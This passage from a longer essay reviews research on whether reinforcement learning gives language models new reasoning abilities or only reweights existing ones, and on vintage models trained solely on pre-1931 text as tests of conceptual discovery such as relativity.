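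A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability, or it may just be more likely to give correct answers that it already gave occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing models before training (base models) and after it, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems even when both models have many attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts.

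In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These columns can move in opposite directions because a benchmark score averages over problems with very different success rates. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has then raised pass@1 from 1% to 45% but lowered pass@256 from 92% to 50%.

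Nearly all the problems that the trained models solved were ones that their base models also solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, all but one of which its base model also solved.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the 821 test problems. They also report that the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, and conclude that it could already have produced them. The perplexity test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens of a solution. If a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive token that the base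 model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A conceptual leap could depend on such a token.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled 7-billion-weight model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the small model's architecture had not been what kept it from solving the additional problems. Training on the stronger model's solutions enabled it to solve problems that training on its own attempts apparently had not.

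### Lucky guesses

A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts may only have guessed the answer. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one about 64% of the time.

The usual way of estimating pass@k does not filter out such guesses. Researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

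1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When k equals n, one correct answer is enough to make this 1, so a single lucky guess counts as a solved problem.

To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues used programming tests that a program is very unlikely to pass by chance, and they removed multiple-choice questions from the problems with pictures. For the AIME, they asked a model to answer without reasoning and discarded the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these. Leaving out one unclear case, it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once for five of the other six. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six.

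Even human readers can disagree about what counts as valid reasoning. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct calculates how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model chose the right method, but it added the numbers of owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that judging the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model appears to solve more problems.

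### Evidence that training can widen a model's reach

Most of the evidence from 2025 supported Yue and colleagues' findings. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across the benchmarks they examined, more questions had a verified correct answer only before training than only after it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but can solve in many. Training concentrates the model's output on a few ways of answering, and the rare successes disappear.

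*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence on the other side. *ProRL* reported that prolonged reinforcement learning helped a model solve tasks on which the base model had done poorly, notably puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. Sun, Cao and colleagues thought that mixed training data made such results hard to interpret, so they built a more controlled benchmark, DELTA. Part of it is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in this form.

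In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore had no successes to reinforce, and the model did not improve. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. After this warm-up, they again rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then rapidly improved to nearly 100%.

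This result rules out the architecture explanation for these puzzles, since the same network eventually solved them. It is less clear whether the model gained a new ability or only came to use a rare one more often. At least 12,800 failed attempts put the base model's average success rate below about 0.02%, but it might still have written a correct program once in a million attempts. Partial credit works like the step-by-step checking described above, because it lets training strengthen the early steps before the model has found any complete solution. On a harder family of puzzles, the same method never produced a complete solution, which is compatible with every explanation.

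*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, reports that reinforcement learning both raised and lowered success over many attempts in the same experiments. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose, but its pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model seldom solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The effect therefore depends on the model, the training problems and the test.

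Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 problems before and after training, using 16 answers per problem from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. For example, when a programming question asked for occurrences of one pattern that were near occurrences of another, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. But 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 17% of the time would be missing from all 16 about one time in twenty.

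Their mathematical account does not require any new strategies. In a simplified model with a fixed library of strategies, suppose that S contains those that training has rewarded most on related problems. After training, the probability of strategy z is

π(z) = π₀(z) / π₀(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise,

where π₀ gives the base model's probabilities. If S contains a strategy that works on a new problem, its probability rises. If S contains none, the trained model can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes solved.

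Changes of this kind can greatly affect pass@k when p is near 1/k. For example, if training raises the probability of a working strategy from 0.0002 to 0.002, pass@1024 rises from about 18% to 87%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the boundary of a model's reasoning as having moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts. This criterion measures practical reach well, but a more frequent old strategy can satisfy it as easily as a new one. The account by Cheng and colleagues assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it shows that reweighting could explain the results, but it cannot show that training never creates a strategy.

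There may be no sharp line between the two. A language model gives at least some probability to almost any text, and Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The search explanation is useful only when the model succeeds much more often than chance, within a number of attempts that someone could afford to run and check.

### Boden's three types of creativity

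A conceptual leap may be harder for reinforcement learning to produce than a correct answer to a familiar kind of problem. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: exploring a familiar space of ideas, combining familiar ideas, and transforming the space itself. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues turned these into three tests of mathematical generalisation. They wrote 40 problem templates and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test.

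| Test | Training and test problems | Effect of training on the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Train on simple cases, such as rectangles in an octagon; test on harder ones, such as rectangles in a dodecagon | Often large gains, which shrink as problems get harder |
| Compositional | Train on two skills separately; test on problems that need both | Typically less than 6 percentage points |
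| Transformative | Train on problems that a familiar method solves; test on similar ones where it fails | Little or none; accuracy often 0% |

On logic puzzles, training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% on problems of familiar difficulty, and the model reached 83% on harder ones. Dziri (2025), summarizing the work for the research institute Ai2, reports average gains of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder versions. But accuracy on the hardest problems about greatest common divisors remained at 3%, even when the training data included every level except the hardest.

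One transformative test asks for the solution of

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

In training, the model learns to list the possible rational solutions of an equation and try each one. Here the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none works. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. Its positive solution is t⁵ = 8, so x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5), or about 0.196. A person who knows the substitution needs only a few lines of algebra, so the difficulty lies in thinking of it.

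The model may have other methods available despite its near-zero scores. On transformative problems about the rank of a matrix, it scored 70% before training and 40% afterwards. It evidently had a method that worked, and practice on the standard problems made it use that method less. This learning bias matches the case in Cheng and colleagues' account where training suppresses every strategy that works.

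The failure to combine skills may also depend on the subject. In another part of DELTA, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on rotating containers and moving containers separately, for example, the model wrote correct programs for containers that did both. It succeeded on such combinations 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. The researchers suggest that pieces of code are easier to join than mathematical strategies. Performance on transformative problems, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly, remained near zero.

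In some OMEGA failures, the model reached the right answer during its reasoning but then abandoned it. Dziri reports that this happened in about 38% of the wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Scoring only the final answers would count these cases as inability, although better checking might have been enough to prevent them.

### Many valid hypotheses, few of them proposed

Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, but many scientific hypotheses can fit the same observations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, tested whether models can find all of them. In one task, the model sees a set of block towers from above and has to propose their heights. If three squares are occupied and each tower can be one to three blocks high, 3³ = 27 arrangements give the same view. In the other tasks, models propose networks of causes or logical rules for how genes interact.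 A program knows every valid hypothesis in advance and measures three things:

- validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations
- uniqueness, the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal
- recovery, the share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds

The researchers normally asked for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. When there were 27 valid block arrangements, the strongest models found nearly all of them. On larger sets, every proposal by the three models below was valid, but they found a much smaller share of the valid arrangements.

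| Model | Recovery of 160 causal networks | Recovery of 125 block arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

For comparison, a program that picks valid hypotheses uniformly at random, with no memory of its earlier picks, would recover about 63% of a large set in the same number of attempts. Most of the models did better, but the task descriptions also included each model's earlier proposals, so the models could have avoided repetition entirely.

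The gene task gives clearer evidence of a bias. In one set of tests, none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three logical operators, although the stronger ones found about half or more of the simpler rules. Tripling the number of allowed proposals did not reliably help. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the arithmetic of rare answers. If a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), and there are M valid hypotheses, its expected recovery after N independent attempts is

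(1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N].

This is pass@N averaged over the hypotheses. If ten hypotheses receive 99.9% of the probability, a thousand attempts will produce at most 11 different hypotheses on average, even if hundreds are valid. Likewise, the 1904 model could produce a thousand accounts that fit the known experiments and all keep the ether, even if it assigns some small probability to an account without it.

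### Hints and light fine-tuning

A different prompt can sometimes recover rules that additional attempts miss. Chen and colleagues asked the models for hypotheses of a stated complexity, such as rules with exactly five operators. Grok-4 then found 17.2% of the complex rules that it had missed entirely, and three other models found 3.4% each. The request did not reveal any rule, so these models must already have been able to produce such rules. But the researchers allocated attempts to each level of complexity according to how many valid rules it contained, which nobody would know in a real investigation. GPT-5's overall recovery also fell by 7.7 points with this method.

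An examiner can judge a hint by how much search could replace it. If the hint is one of 20 possible messages, a harness can try all 20, which requires 20 times as many attempts and some way to recognise the right result. Success with such a hint therefore supports the search explanation. An examiner could ask the 1904 model to list 20 assumptions of its physics, and then to develop a theory without each of them in turn. If one of those theories abandons absolute time, the model has needed only organised search. Telling it to treat Lorentz's local time as real time would give it the answer. Asking it to consider what "simultaneous" means for moving observers falls in between, because this identifies the important concept but not how to use it.

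Even a modest hint needs a control, such as a separate prompt telling the model to doubt a sound assumption like the conservation of energy. If the model just as readily develops and defends a theory without that assumption, its success with the right hint shows that it can follow a suggestion, but doesn't show that it can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Light fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, can also teach the missing rule instead of revealing a hidden ability, as the 64 sums with zero may have done. By contrast, Dziri describes a 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, in which reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen models by more than 10 points even when the rewards were random or incorrect. Such rewards contain no useful information about the answers, so the training must have brought out something the models could already do. Studies that use reinforcement learning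 to reveal hidden ability could include random rewards as a control.

In another DELTA experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues replaced the partial-credit warm-up with training on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One family required the factory to recognise patterns of colours, and the other required it to treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers. Only the model trained on pattern recognition went on to master the target puzzles, which also involve finding a sequence of colours. Both models had practised the invented language, so familiarity with it was not enough. The pattern puzzles apparently taught part of the method that the target needed, so the base model's failure was at least partly due to missing examples.

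In a model trained on physics up to 1904, reinforcement learning on solved problems of the period could make a conceptual leap harder to find. The training would mostly reward answers that assume absolute time, just as training on the standard matrix problems in OMEGA rewarded a method that failed on the new ones. If the model never questioned absolute time after this training, an examiner would still have to sample the base model, which might occasionally question it.

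## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

Several developers have now built real counterparts of the 1904 model by training language models entirely on old text. In principle, these allow a cleaner test than any commercial model, because a model that states an idea nobody had published by its cut-off date cannot have copied it from its training data. But the models are still weak, and some have accidentally been trained on later text.

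### The Einstein Test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He said a system that did this would be artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

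A more detailed version of the Einstein Test followed in May 2026. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The examiners describe the unsolved problems of the time and try not to hint at the solution. If the system requests an experiment that was feasible at the time, they supply the result. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

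Access to experiments would help with diagnosis, because a system that can request any measurement possible in the period is less likely to fail for lack of a fact. Otherwise the test gives only a pass or a fail, and any of the four explanations could account for a fail.

The meaning of a pass depends on the cut-off date of the training data. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict how much the Sun bends starlight. Training data that included everything up to 1911 would therefore already contain the principle, which Zahavy regards as the real jump. A test of his claim would need training data that stops before the 1907 paper.

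### A model from 1900

In his April 2026 essay *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla described a small experiment with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights that he trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it physics problems that scientists solved only later. The prompts supplied the contradictions that had troubled physicists, and a modern language model judged the answers. Hla reported partial successes but doubted how much they showed.

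Such doubts are reasonable, because stating the contradiction in the prompt gives away part of the discovery, namely which area of physics is in trouble. The judge has also already learned the correct theory. If a model writes vaguely that light may consist of definite portions, the judge can easily interpret this as a description of photons, even when the model's other answers don't support that reading.

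Text from vintage models is easy to over-interpret. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked it to explain modern things. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". The researchers value such answers as clues to how people of the period classified the world, but a reader looking for insight can find some in almost any odd comparison. Two humanities scholars also mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output.

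A more basic problem with Hla's experiment is that GPT-1900 is a poor model by any standard. He reports a score of 0.1400 on CORE, a combined score for a set of standard language-model tests, compared with 0.2602 for a model trained on modern web text. CORE adjusts each test for guessing, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means every answer is right:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

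On four-option questions, an adjusted score of 0.14 corresponds to about 36% correct answers, and 0.26 to about 45%. The web-trained model was therefore not a strong reasoner either, and GPT-1900's margin over chance was only about half as large.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-1900 on school science in *A Language Model from 1913*. It got 36.7% of the easier questions right and 23.9% of the harder ones, where random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77.4% and 51.6%. Some of the questions presuppose modern knowledge, but a model that answers the harder school science questions at about the level of chance would probably fail on relativity whatever the obstacle to conceptual leaps is.

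Hla has also released a model that almost matches the imaginary one of 1904. The page for *GPT-1905*, published under his user name, mhla, describes the same kind of network trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. According to the page, its training covered Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work but not special relativity. However, the question and the model's reasoning must together fit within 2,048 tokens, which is perhaps three pages of prose, and less if the text contains many equations. The long chains of thought that modern models use for physics would not fit.

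### talkie and its modern twin

The largest experiment so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose 1930 as the last year because American works up to then are in the public domain. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because physicists had already been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1930. But it could still be tested on later discoveries, and Levine and colleagues mention Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography.

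They have not yet reported an attempt at any of these. Instead, they tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few working programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though the vintage models slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small modification of an example in the prompt.

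The most interesting success concerned a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the encoding function is

E(x) = (x + 5) mod 26.

The prompt contained a program for this function and asked for one that decodes the result. The model copied the program and changed the plus sign to a minus sign, which gives the correct answer:

D(x) = (x − 5) mod 26.

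Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model changed one character of a rule it had just read, which makes this a clear example of one-step generalisation. The notation was new but the concept was not, since people had been writing about ciphers and subtraction for centuries before 1930.

Even the claim about inverse functions needs more evidence. In 100 attempts, a model that usually copies the example and occasionally makes a random change might produce the minus sign by luck. The answer would be more convincing if it appeared in most of the attempts. Testing the model on a problem that requires a different edit would also help. For example, an examiner could ask for a program that encodes a message twice, which requires replacing 5 with 10 and keeping the plus sign.

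To find out how much of talkie's weakness comes from its data, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web text. The twin has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of computation in training, according to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*. The twin did better than talkie on average, especially on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

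If the twin solves a problem and talkie does not, the network's design and size cannot be the reason, since both models share them. The Python test shows little beyond this, because the web contains a great deal of Python and talkie's corpus should contain none. The twin is even less informative about discoveries. Its training data describes Turing's machine, so its success would show that a network of this size can store and use the idea, but not that the same network could have arrived at it in 1930.

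The two sets of training data also differ in more than their dates. The old text has more transcription errors, a different mix of subjects and an older style. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study how people's views of the past change when they talk to it. They point out that no available model differs from a vintage one in its cut-off alone. A better twin for the Python test would be trained on modern text with all references to computers removed and artificial transcription errors added. If that model programmed as badly as talkie, the missing facts would explain talkie's poor programming better than the age and style of its training text.

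### How much the wording matters

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of style directly. They trained a vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a training cut-off at the end of 1913. They tested it and several others on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday situation. Then they kept only the questions on timeless topics, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite 2,048 of them in older prose.

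| Model | Original questions | Timeless topics | Timeless topics in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern topics made little difference. The older wording raised the scores of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about four points and lowered those of the modern models by seven and twelve. Because the rewritten questions described the same situations, part of a vintage model's low score comes from unfamiliar wording. An examiner should therefore question the 1904 model in the language of a 1904 physics journal.

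Style doesn't explain most of the weakness, though. Even when the questions were in older prose, Qwen3-4B beat every vintage model in the table, including one with three times as many weights. On the original questions, talkie, with 13 billion weights, only roughly matched GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion.

### What the old text leaves out

Much of the shortfall may come from the quality of the text. Texts from 1930 were published on paper, so software has to read the words from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on the same old texts in different transcriptions. For a given amount of computation, models trained on the output of conventional text recognition achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. More recent recognition systems, which use language models, make fewer errors,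 but the researchers found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts.

The damage to physics texts is probably worse than these averages suggest. Conventional systems struggle with all but the simplest layouts, so they are likely to misread displayed equations. Cleaning can make matters worse. To remove recognition errors from their corpus, Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters, and they dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters from their main source. These rules are sensible for novels and sermons, but in a physics journal they could delete the line that states Lorentz's equation and keep the sentences around it.

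TypewriterLM's corpus also contains little of the research literature. Of its 54 billion tokens, 97.7% came from one collection of digitised books from Harvard Library. Some of those books are about science, but the dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society in London, makes up 0.13% of the corpus. Training made about two and a half passes through the corpus, for a total of about 140 billion tokens.

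Language also leaves gaps in the training data. All the vintage models discussed here trained mainly or entirely on English, while Planck and Einstein published mostly in German and Poincaré in French. Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis*, which denies that there is an absolute time, came out in 1902 but was not translated into English until 1905. An English model with a 1904 cut-off would therefore lack one of the texts that could help it arrive at special relativity. If it failed to question absolute time, missing data would be the obvious first explanation to consider.

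### How later knowledge gets in

Text from after the cutoff date can slip into a vintage model's training data, so Levine and colleagues' description of these models as "contamination-free by construction" is too strong in general. It is fair for a Python test, since a stray document from 1950 would not teach a model Python. But in their own results, a version of talkie that was asked who was president of the United States in 1936 answered Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. The 13-billion-weight model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through.

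Old books can contain newer text, such as a modern introduction or an editor's footnote. Catalogue dates can also mislead. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it answered 1918, five years after its cut-off. They traced the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Their filter used the library's main date for each item, which for a series can be the year of the first volume. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they found a likely source in the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

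The same mistake could be serious for the Einstein Test. The journal *Nature* began in 1869, and if a library catalogue gives every volume that date, a filter that relies on catalogue dates would let in decades of articles about relativity.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure how much later information had leaked into several vintage models. They asked the models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model judge the answers. Under the looser criterion, an answer counted if it contained some correct information not given in the question. The stricter criterion also required the right year.

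| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled (loose) | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (loose) | Later events recalled (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures for talkie and GPT-1900 are for versions trained further to follow instructions. The TypewriterLM row is for the one of two such versions that did better on the strict criterion.

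The low numbers for later events are partly due to the models' poor recall in general. TimeCapsule recalled no later events, but it recalled almost nothing about earlier ones either. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events under the loose criterion. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% recall of later events would mean that about 3% of them are somewhere in its training data. This rough estimate may be too high if some correct answers were lucky guesses, or too low because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

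A list of events is also a weak test for leaked ideas, because a misdated text can contain the ideas without mentioning any of the events. Luo and colleagues raise a similar concern about social values from after 1913, which are hard to detect with questions about facts.

Surprise at later events is another common check. A model's surprise at a text is

bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

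where P is the probability that the model gives the text. A higher value means that the model found the text less predictable. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cut-off and 1.60 for those after it, and talkie showed a similar rise. This confirms that most of the later world is missing from their data. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot rule out leakage, because an average over hundreds of events would hardly change if a few of them had leaked. For a single discovery, one leaked explanation may be enough.

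### Teaching a vintage model to answer questions

Leakage can continue after the main training. A model that has only learned to continue old text does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations, which usually come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Even if those answers contain no forbidden fact, they may pass on a modern way of framing a problem. This is another reason to be cautious about the partial successes in Hla's experiment.

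Levine and colleagues first built questions and answers for talkie from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally trained the model on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The researchers concede that this kind of training inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After such training, an earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in the style of an internet list.

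TypewriterLM's training was stricter than talkie's. Each answer it learned from could contain only words from a particular passage published by 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model helped write questions to fit these answers. Luo and colleagues also built the model's tokens from the old text, so that even its vocabulary would not come from modern sources. The resulting model is less contaminated by modern text than talkie, but also less capable. It is unclear how much of the difference in capability comes from the stricter training, because talkie is also larger and learned from more text.

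### Modern models with their knowledge hidden

Since vintage models are weak, one alternative is to make a strong modern model ignore what happened after a chosen date. The simplest way is to instruct it to do so. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three modern models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. The instructions worked best when the question asked directly about a later fact, and were less reliable when later knowledge only affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 1913 has to predict the next year's trade between France and Germany without letting its knowledge of the war influence the prediction.

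The table gives the share of such indirect questions on which the models chose the answer that fitted the cut-off.

| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best of the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 71.2% |

The new prompts in the last column ask a model to restate its cut-off, or to recall relevant facts and their dates, before it answers. They helped, but every model still failed on more than a quarter of the questions. Asking the models to reason step by step clearly lowered two of the three scores. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cut-off. If so, the method works worst for conceptual leaps such as relativity, which nobody expects a model to derive without a long chain of thought.

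Step-by-step reasoning did help on a simpler test, in which Llama had to say whether a named event had ever occurred. It denied that the later events had occurred 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 82% with step-by-step reasoning. The best combination of prompts reached about 90%. All three models are older than the current frontier models, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But a model that follows it perfectly may defend absolute time because it concludes that a physicist in 1904 would believe in it. Its failure would then show how well it plays the role, even if it could have found the alternative.

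A second substitute is unlearning, in which developers change a model's weights so that it loses particular knowledge. Asai and colleagues did not test unlearning by further training. With relativity, it would be hard to decide what to remove. Modern text mentions the theory in accounts of satellite navigation, particle accelerators and nuclear energy, and its ideas shape how textbooks explain even older physics. Removing only explicit statements of the theory would leave these hints in place, while removing everything related could damage the knowledge of mechanics and electromagnetism that the model needs for the discovery. Researchers would also have to show that the knowledge was gone, since a model may stop stating a fact while its weights still encode it.

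The third approach is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark scientific results into puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary, and test whether models can reconstruct the solutions. This avoids weakening the model and makes simple recall harder, but a strong model may still recognise a problem's structure without its usual words. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on disguised versions of test puzzles raised a model's score considerably, so rewording a problem does not rule out help from the training data.

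Someone who disguises special relativity as a puzzle already knows the answer, so they will naturally include the facts that turned out to matter. The physicists of 1904 had to pick those facts out of a large body of results about electrons, magnets and the ether. A frontier model could solve the puzzle and still be unable to do that. But if it failed, that would be more informative than a vintage model's failure, because it has the algebra and general reasoning that the puzzle requires.

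### How large a vintage model would have to be

For now, a vintage model's failure to make a discovery could simply reflect its weakness, and a success could come from leakage. The first problem should shrink as the models grow. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a transformer is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats.

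| Model | Weights | Tokens | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ operations |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² operations |

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ operations. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in the summer of 2026. In September their page still listed the release as planned, and Yakura and colleagues still described the existing model, talkie, as one of the largest vintage models.

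Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022. At talkie's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a trillion tokens would suit a model with about 50 billion weights. Training it would take about 15 times as much computation as talkie, which a large AI company could easily afford. The supply of text is the tighter limit. Llama-3 70B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and no library holds that much text from before 1931. An earlier cut-off leaves even less. More text survives from before 1914 than TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, but a corpus for the Einstein Test would probably need several languages and much better transcription to reach a trillion.

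A model at the level of the original ChatGPT would still have only modest ability in physics. Its failure to propose Einstein's two postulates would be informative about conceptual leaps only if it could do the rest of the work. An examiner could test this by giving it the postulates and asking it to derive Lorentz's equations, and by setting problems that physicists had solved before the cut-off, with the solutions removed from the training data. If a model passed both tests but never questioned absolute time in many thousands of attempts, that would be good evidence against the search explanation and against a general lack of data. The model could still have failed because training had favoured the wrong assumption or because the corpus lacked a few crucial texts.

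A model's failure to make a conceptual leap might start to be evidence of a deeper limit only if the model has at least about 50 billion weights and was trained on at least about a trillion tokens, and the real threshold could be much higher. Modern models also owe much of their skill in physics to training on solved problems after pretraining. Developers of models trained only on older text could imitate this with textbooks and exam papers from the period, but that might strengthen the assumptions the model has to give up.

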